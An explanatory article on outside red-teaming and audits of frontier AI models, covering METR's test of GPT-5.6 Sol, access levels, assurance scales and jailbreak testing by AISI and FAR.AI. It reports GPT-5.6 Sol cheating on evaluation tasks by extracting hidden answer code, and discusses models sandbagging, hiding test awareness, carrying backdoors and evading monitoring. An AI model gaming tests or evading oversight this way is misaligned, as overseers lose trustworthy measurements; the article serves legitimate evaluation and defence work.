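# Third-party red-teaming and external audits of frontier AI models

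## What external red-teaming and auditing of frontier models are

External red-teaming and auditing are ways for people outside an AI company to check its frontier models and how it handles the risks they pose. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, and developers are the companies that train them and decide on their release. Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find where it fails or does harm so that the developer can fix it. Auditors check a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion. Non-profit groups, commercial firms and government institutes all do this work. Most have only the access of an ordinary customer, but a few get greater access before release under an agreement with the developer.

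### One engagement, from contract to release

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit research group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It examined how far the model could get on software and research tasks, and whether it could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) mostly left aside alignment, or whether a model behaves as its makers intend, because it judged that limited ability still does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

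OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which has neither the filters around the model nor its trained refusals. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also sent a guide to its Codex harness (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks) and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR exercise.

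METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheated runs were excluded. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

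OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the draft. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and had no say over conclusions about risk. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone, or make "any other changes we considered problematic", which does not rule out small deletions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

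OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the contracts that give it control over what outside testers publish. Testers need written approval before publishing, and anything they learn from a model counts as OpenAI's confidential information if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Releasing the model therefore loosens the testers' obligations.

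OpenAI made the release decision. On June 26, the day METR's report came out, the company opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of trusted partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the restriction to a request from the US government and does not mention METR. OpenAI dates the wider release to July.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification, audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, a qualified party conducts a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that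 stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Red-teaming is better thought of as a method that an audit or evaluation can include. The tester searches creatively for failures instead of following a checklist.

An evaluator measures what a model can do, including whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how biosecurity specialists tested the model for this ability after OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters. The model scored 68% on a test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine points above its predecessor, and it beat every human expert on each of four knowledge tests.

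A red-teamer tries to get the dangerous part of that knowledge out of the protected version. SecureBio's later test of the safeguards was not quite red-teaming. It used a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse over 90%. A red-teamer would then reword the refused prompts until the model answered some of them.

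A verifier would test a single claim, such as OpenAI's statement that classifiers check biological output as the model generates it, and that in higher-risk cases a larger model may review the conversation before the user sees anything. To confirm this, the verifier would need system logs and a list of every product that uses the model. An auditor would go further and ask whether OpenAI had followed its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. The auditor would need to find out who looks at a figure like 66% and what they do about it, whether staff who use the model internally work under the same protections, and how well the company guards the model against theft.

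The labels on published reports follow these distinctions only loosely. The UK's AI Security Institute uses "expert red teaming" for sessions in which specialists probe a model's abilities as well as its safeguards, whereas OpenAI reserves "red teaming" for stress-testing safeguards. METR's (2026) "evaluation" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Neither document offers the guarantee of an audit.

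Whether proper audits of frontier AI exist yet depends on how strictly one defines an audit. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist in December 2025. Yet in the same paper they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The lowest level probably falls well short of the auditing they call for, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

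### Who does the work

METR focuses on what models can do on their own over long tasks, and also reviews developers' written arguments about risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists Apollo's work under sandbagging and the UK institute's under alignment and monitorability. SecureBio covers biological misuse and follows its own rules, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a non-profit lab, develops tools for studying how models behave and how they work internally.

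The two government bodies that matter most are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. AISI can bring national security expertise to its tests that private groups lack. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, works on auditing standards but does not conduct audits.

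OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for its assessments, though it accepts model access and free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body, so its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is their own account. It describes three functions of outside assessment.

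- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun selected tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. They may review the method, asking for example whether a biology test captures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Or they may follow the whole chain of reasoning from test results to the decision to release.
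- Robustness means that assessors ignore the developer's tests and apply their own, including attacks on the safeguards, to see if the safety claim survives.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra hands. The Forum concedes that this is less about evaluating safety claims.

The forms OpenAI described in November 2025 match these fairly well. Its "independent evaluations" are open-ended tests by outside teams using their own methods, such as METR's time horizon work. Its "methodology reviews" are confirmation. Its third form, probing by subject-matter experts, is closest to supplementation. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had specialists test their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, then score how much the answers would help a novice.

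The clearest case of a methodology review concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) OpenAI released for anyone to download. Because anyone could then retrain the model for harmful purposes, OpenAI did so itself to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results and collecting recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The record is unusually open, but the assessors were still judging an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run.

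Assessments done for confirmation or robustness can in principle produce findings that embarrass a developer, but those done for supplementation mostly cannot. When a release document lists outside partners, it rarely distinguishes between these kinds of assessment. Both the Forum and OpenAI present outside assessment as a complement to internal work.

### How a government institute plans a test

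*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models. AISI uses automated question sets, longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, expert red-teaming, and human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using, say, a search engine.

These tests vary widely in the time and effort they take, so AISI arranged them in tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, AISI moves to a standard tier, which adds manual work on elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance) and new attack strategies and takes another week or two. The top tier, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks. A false negative in the light tests would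 prevent the more intensive ones from starting, and AISI lists this as an open question.

Time is short because a release is often imminent, so AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and even the form of its headline claims before it starts testing the model. It compares this practice to preregistration in science. Private evaluators also get little time. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio (2026) had GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. Either period would be long enough for AISI's middle tier but hardly for its top one.

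AISI also asked developers for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to turn safeguards off, permission to fine-tune, and regular talks with the engineers who know the model best. Even with all that, it declined to certify any system as safe because it judged the science too young.

### A short history

OpenAI says it began using independent evaluations of unreleased models with GPT-4. METR, then a team called ARC Evals, published its report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US followed with its own. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dates this network of government institutes to November 2024. The network now includes nine countries and the European Union. It has dropped "safety" from its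 name, as have the British and American institutes.

Private testing grew over the same years but still covered few developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations up to September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with a company, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. It did the other three on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement.

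In 2026 attention shifted from individual models to the companies that develop them. METR ran two broader risk assessment exercises, from February to March and from August to October. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this shift on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before the final version reaches outside testers. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded work inside the company. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

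### The kinds of evidence

Attack tests give the most lopsided evidence, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that those particular testers did not get through in the time they had.

Capability tests tend to give a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since better prompting or tools might draw out more. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim that its results were close to a model's full ability. Cheating of the kind METR found can make a score overstate what the model can do.

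Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, and they are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may notice tests less often, or it may just mention them less. Incidents from real use avoid some of this difficulty, but outsiders learn of them only if the developer detects and reports them. METR therefore found it mildly reassuring that OpenAI had reported misbehaviour, and added that a much cleaner record in future models could be a worse sign.

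Reviews of company documents test the company's argument more than its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether Anthropic gave enough information for each major claim, whether the analysis holds up, and whether the reviewers agree. For another review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A careful reviewer can find bad reasoning this way but will struggle to notice a fact that the company left out.

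Assessments from inside a company are meant to close that gap. METR argues that no ordinary pre-release test can show whether models are merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because the evidence is in internal systems.

Records of what developers did with the findings are another kind of evidence, and they help show whether the testing changes anything. These records are sparse, and much of the information in them comes from the developers themselves.

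## How access limits what an outside tester can conclude

Outside testers may need only a customer account to show that a model can do something dangerous. Access matters more when they find nothing, because that result has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have hidden the ability. The testers may have prompted the model badly, the model may have deliberately underperformed, or the company may have supplied a different version from the one customers use. Each additional kind of access helps rule out one or two of these explanations.

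### From the public interface to staff interviews

Testers who have only the public interface see what customers see. If they find a prompt that gets past the safeguards, they can conclude that the product has that weakness, but little about what the underlying model could do if the safeguards failed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards obscure the full extent of the model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of queries can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. Testers who wait for the public version also cannot influence the decision to release it.

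Developers can remove the first of these problems by giving testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse, and by switching off the classifiers, the separate models that screen prompts and answers. If this version still fails at a weapons task after serious effort, testers have decent evidence that the released one would fail too. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that testers should get somewhat deeper access than users will, so that their failure to find a danger counts for more. Testers can't use a helpful-only model to measure how often a real user would get a dangerous answer, since that depends on the safeguards the developers have removed.

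Reasoning traces help testers tell whether a model could not do a task or chose not to. If a trace shows that the model recognised a task as dangerous and deliberately gave a weak answer, the tester knows that the low score understates its ability. But an innocent-looking trace does not prove that the model was trying. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards. Such a plan might not appear in the written reasoning.

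Testers who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on examples they choose, can try to bring out abilities that prompting does not reach. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do, and consider it especially valuable for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. If fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, testers can conclude that anyone with similar data and a similar budget could do the same. This does not show that the released model would display the behaviour without fine-tuning, because the testers' training may have introduced it.

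Testers with access to a model's weights and internals can examine more than its behaviour. They can read and alter its activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, and use gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without such access to doing biology without a microscope. One method they list searches gradient patterns for phrases that trigger a hidden backdoor. Testers could use it to establish that a model has a backdoor even if none of its sampled answers had revealed one.

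Testers with access to a model's internals still could not conclude that it is safe in use. Tlaie and Farrell argue that testers can find harmful capabilities by examining internals, regardless of how a company deploys the model, but they concede that the same model can behave very differently across applications, which makes its inherent risk harder to judge. Most of the evidence for methods that examine internals also comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed model.

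Even partial access to a model's internals helps testers estimate how often it gives rare harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Log-probabilities, which measure how likely each possible next piece of text is, let testers calculate the chance of a particular answer directly, but only for wordings they think to check.

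A reviewer can learn things from a company's documents that no test of its model can reveal. Apollo Research gives the example of whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. A reviewer with the full transcripts of internal tests might also discover that a reassuringly low score came from poor testing. But a reviewer cannot conclude from documents alone that staff follow them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams about how they make decisions in practice, and to compare the answers with the written rules. If several engineers separately describe a release check that their team skips when a deadline is close, the auditor can conclude that the control is weaker in practice than on paper. Interviews can't establish that the company has no secret training run, because the people interviewed may not know about it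 or may not say.

### Two scales with similar names

In January 2026, two groups proposed ways of grouping these kinds of access into levels. Charnock and colleagues grade the access a developer gives, while Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

Charnock and colleagues call their lowest level, AL1, black-box access, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. AL1 offers somewhat more than that name suggests, including the helpful-only version, the chain of thought, versions saved during training, the ability to turn filters on and off, and basic information about training data and safeguards. They recommend AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, since testers with this access will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities.

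AL2, or grey-box access, adds log-probabilities, the filters' results for individual prompts, unrestricted fine-tuning, and details of how the company ran its own tests. It suits models with a significant jump in capability, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide it today. AL3, or white-box access, adds activations, gradients, the filters themselves with their exact thresholds, and full internal test reports. It is meant for cases where the release decision depends on the results, or where the tools for protecting the model's secrets are good enough.

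Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers at least 20 business days at access levels AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. The three levels are their proposed interpretations of "appropriate" access, which the EU Code of Practice calls for but doesn't define. Setting the same minimum for AL1 and AL2 is odd, because the paper also describes AL1 testers as having too little time to design their own tests. Testers often get less than the minimum. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended minimum.

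More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. Testers who had the whole training dataset but could not see inside the model would still struggle to find a backdoor. Deep access is also of little use to a team that has only a few days to work with it.

Brundage and colleagues start from the errors an audit could still contain. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. They stress that the cost figures are very uncertain.

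| Level | Typical length | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
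| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Long-studied cryptographic methods are sound | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because outside assessments at the time were mostly one-off snapshots of a model, were done under confidential contracts, and relied heavily on what the company said. They admit that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are a partial step in that direction.

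AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because nobody has reliable tools for checking a whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would see into every model and follow major decisions as the company made them. To be sure that no large training run was missing, they would also need a full account of the company's computing power, which is technically hard to produce. At AAL-4, they would have to catch a company that was actively trying to cheat. That would take chips that certify what they have run, logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, and destructive testing of sample chips for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses like checking an agreement between the United States and China. They guess that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment starts soon, but they mark both dates as uncertain.

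The scales classify access differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access. Readers need to know which scale a report uses to understand what it means by "level 1 access".

### One claim at four levels

If a company states that its filter blocks requests for weapons help, readers still don't know which products have the filter, how often it works, or how determined an attacker it can stop.

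At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks testing the model on a private set of weapons questions, with the filter on and then off, and trying some attacks. Comparing the two runs separates the requests the filter blocks from those the model itself refuses. The auditor could report that, on the version tested, the filter stopped, say, 97% of the requests the model would otherwise have answered, and that a short red-teaming effort found no reliable way around it. The auditor would be relying on the company's statement that customers get the same filter with the same settings.

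An AAL-2 auditor would check that the audited model is the one in use, which statistical signatures of the model's output can confirm. The auditor would also rerun some of the company's own filter tests, read about past failures, and ask staff who is allowed to change the threshold that triggers the filter. This supports a conclusion about the products examined, including whether staff followed the company's rules in releasing them. But a special version for one large customer could still be running without a filter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the most visible system and treating it as typical.

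At AAL-3, the audit covers every model and the monitoring is continuous. If an engineer relaxed the threshold, the auditors would find out, and their earlier conclusion would lapse until they had reviewed the change. They would also examine how the company guards the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filter. They could then conclude that the filter had been active on every known deployment since a certain date, as long as nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

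AAL-4 removes that last condition. Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs would have to show that no unfiltered copy was running anywhere, even if the company had tried to hide one.

Even with more access, testers can't be certain that the filter blocks dangerous requests. Someone may later invent an attack that no auditor tried, or split a weapons project into questions that each look harmless. Higher levels of access give testers stronger evidence about where and when the filter runs, but do less to show how it would handle a new attack. Direct access to the filter helps more with that, because testers can then search systematically for its weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes some access of this kind, including several versions of their filters, details of the design, and the scores that the filters assign.

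### Giving access without giving away the model

Developers have security reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With support from Google, they held three workshops, consulted 39 experts in all, and rated each kind of access against dangers such as model theft, accidental leaks and stolen credentials. They rated permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest, because an intruder could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Ordinary queries were among the least risky, but even these can help a rival train a copy.

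Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real cases involve an evaluation. The closest is LLaMA, whose weights ended up on a public file-sharing network after Meta sent the model to approved researchers in 2023. That leak is a good argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting testers work on the developer's own machines.

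In on-site work, testers come to the developer's offices or use laptops that the developer issues and monitors, so the weights stay where they are. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell described this as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by Charnock, Tlaie and six colleagues, recommends that developers start hosting outside assessors now, partly because working inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

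Another method is to show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. Brundage and colleagues take the idea from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files but stays out of any decision that the information could distort. Two auditors might inspect the weapons filter's thresholds on-site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, for example, and tell their colleagues only whether the claim holds. The drawback is that almost nobody else can check their judgement.

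Privacy-preserving methods rely partly on software and hardware to protect confidential information. In the simplest version, the developer provides an interface through which testers can analyse a model's internals but not copy its weights. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a chip, goes further by running the testers' questions on the developer's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in production. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

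Hurel and colleagues also want more ordinary precautions: login credentials that expire automatically, background screening of testers, session logs, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous discoveries, and an obligation to destroy data afterwards. They assign the technical measures to the developer and treat most of the procedures and contract terms as a joint responsibility.

Some of these precautions protect the developer but reduce the testers' privacy. A developer that reviews session logs and query patterns learns what the testers are looking for, and could prepare its next model for the same questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators have too little privacy. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments where the company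 can't watch or influence the tests. That is hard to reconcile with the logging described in the RUSI paper. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

### The objection that access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection to much of this. The article was published in September, just after leading developers committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and it examines how to make sure the results are useful. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

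METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the safeguards off and the raw chain of thought visible, but it still had no sound way to score a model that cheats. Access to the weights would probably not have solved this. Access can also draw auditors' attention to the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily end up examining whatever is easiest to understand instead of what matters most for risk.

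One response to limited access is to set standards for what evaluators infer from it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims. An evaluator testing the claim that a filter covers every internal tool knows what finding would count against it, whereas one with a general invitation to look around may not. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Readers could then discount any conclusion that goes further than the access allowed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the model version and safety settings behind each conclusion, and to withdraw the conclusion if these change materially.

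Standards like these would prevent many bad inferences, but they would not supply missing measurements. Some are also still incomplete, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how big a change should trigger a new review. Careful inference also cannot replace access. A tester with a customer account could not rule out a secret training run under any standard of evidence. The Brookings title is therefore right as a warning, but it is not an argument against deeper access.

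The standard for refused access may be the hardest to apply. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A financial auditor who cannot see the books can decline to give an opinion on the accounts, and a listed company badly needs that opinion. But most AI evaluators still depend on the developer's goodwill to be invited back, and they could lose that goodwill by drawing an adverse inference.

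## Attack tests on a model's safeguards

Attacking a model's safeguards requires only a customer account, and testers call a successful attack a jailbreak. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, attack patterns that each work across many harmful requests, because someone planning a cyberattack or a weapon needs answers to dozens of questions and gains little from a trick that works once.

An attacker usually has to get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse requests that clearly enable harmful hacking. A fast classifier flags exchanges about cybersecurity, and a second model checks those and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering the monitors. Whether an attack counts as a success depends on which layers the test includes. When expert red-teamers attacked GPT-5.5's biology safeguards,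 they got forbidden answers out of the model itself through sustained effort, but the classifier caught the serious cases.

### Designing a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to first write down what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. For example, a usage rule against cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the safeguards, evidence and plan are sufficient.

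The claims an attack test can support depend on the attacker it uses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a claim of robustness against experts requires a test with the strongest credible attack under a stated budget, including any custom software an expert would build. A test with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look more likely or more severe than it is.

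Testers also need a list of requests that a model should never fulfil. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, used two sets of 180 requests when it compared four models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes both sets, which are spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber harm. For the more technical set, two experts rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing its substance. A request that could easily be innocent is a poor test item, because a model that answers it has not clearly failed. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have industrial and educational uses.

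A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a list of harmful requests, so a good test includes legitimate requests too. OpenAI's advisers on GPT-5.5 pointed out that much authorised research into software flaws should stay available. A list written by the developer can show whether the safeguards block what the developer decided to prohibit, but not whether those decisions were right.

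Testers can limit their effort by time, money or number of attempts. FAR.AI tested attacks in three stages. It first ran 1,500 attacks on eight requests per area of harm and dropped any that worked on fewer than half. It then ran the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, applied the same cutoff, and finally ran those still left on all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal in an area if it worked on at least 75% of the requests there.

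Three automated judges scored the answers. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if all three found that it complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the harmful content on a prepared checklist. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology.

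Those misses could matter a good deal because the bar for a universal attack is 75%. If they were spread evenly across answers, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short. In biology, even an attack that always worked would average only 67%. The misses probably cluster among vague or partial answers, so a strong attack would lose fewer points. Still, FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

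The human labellers were experts in red-teaming, not chemistry or biology. They checked only that an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, so the scores also do not establish that the answers were correct.

After the test, the testers privately report working attacks to the developer. FAR.AI, for example, gave the affected companies full transcripts and published only abridged ones. The developer tries to reproduce the attack, changes the safeguards and, ideally, sends the new version back for retesting. The testers can quickly check that the old attack now fails. It is more useful to find out whether a modified attack would succeed, but that can take as much work as the original test.

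Even a successful retest applies only to the version tested. FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, experts from AISI attacked its cyber safeguards using malicious queries that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI, the experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which got the model to produce forbidden content for all of them. The jailbreak also worked in longer tasks, where the model acts as an agent over several turns.

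OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation.

Outside red-teamers had also run separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards, including on longer tasks, and the final configuration blocked every serious, verified jailbreak from those campaigns. But OpenAI had already seen those attacks and had time to prepare for them, so a new attempt by the team that had just succeeded in six hours would have been much more informative.

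The test therefore shows that the version before the fixes had a serious weakness, but not how long the same experts would have needed with the version customers got. The fixes might have raised the time from six hours to sixty, or the experts might have found a variant of their attack in twenty minutes.

AISI's tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, give some reason to doubt the fixes. According to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a cybersecurity vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. OpenAI seems to have been better at stopping individual attacks than at removing the weaknesses that allowed them.

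### How the effort has changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI often also reports how much expert time an attack took, which is more informative than reporting only that the attack succeeded.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse. On the second, this took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the progress in preventing biological misuse to additional layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, and to faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers report.

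Two systems in one of the best-defended areas don't establish a general trend, and AISI calls the progress uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI put the effort needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of downloadable models can switch off any outside monitor and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls.

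In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology, so the six hours of expert time it took to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards looks like an improvement. The comparison is loose, though, because the models, the requests and the attackers' tools all differ. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does part of the search, experts can do more in each hour, and a safeguard could get stronger without taking more hours to break.

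AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI judged that how much work the company had put into its defences mattered more.

### Expert teams, competitions and bounties

The attacks in that comparison came from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition that AISI ran in 2025 with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, a scale no expert team could match. A crowd also tries ideas that specialists might not think of, and because everyone attacks the same models, the results can be used to compare companies. Gray Swan uses attacks from the competitions in its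 own tests of new releases.

Such large counts can be misleading because participants have good reason to reuse an attack that works. Thousands of successes may come from a handful of weaknesses. A low success rate can be just as misleading, because it averages the best entrants with first-time participants, and a malicious user needs only one of the attacks that worked.

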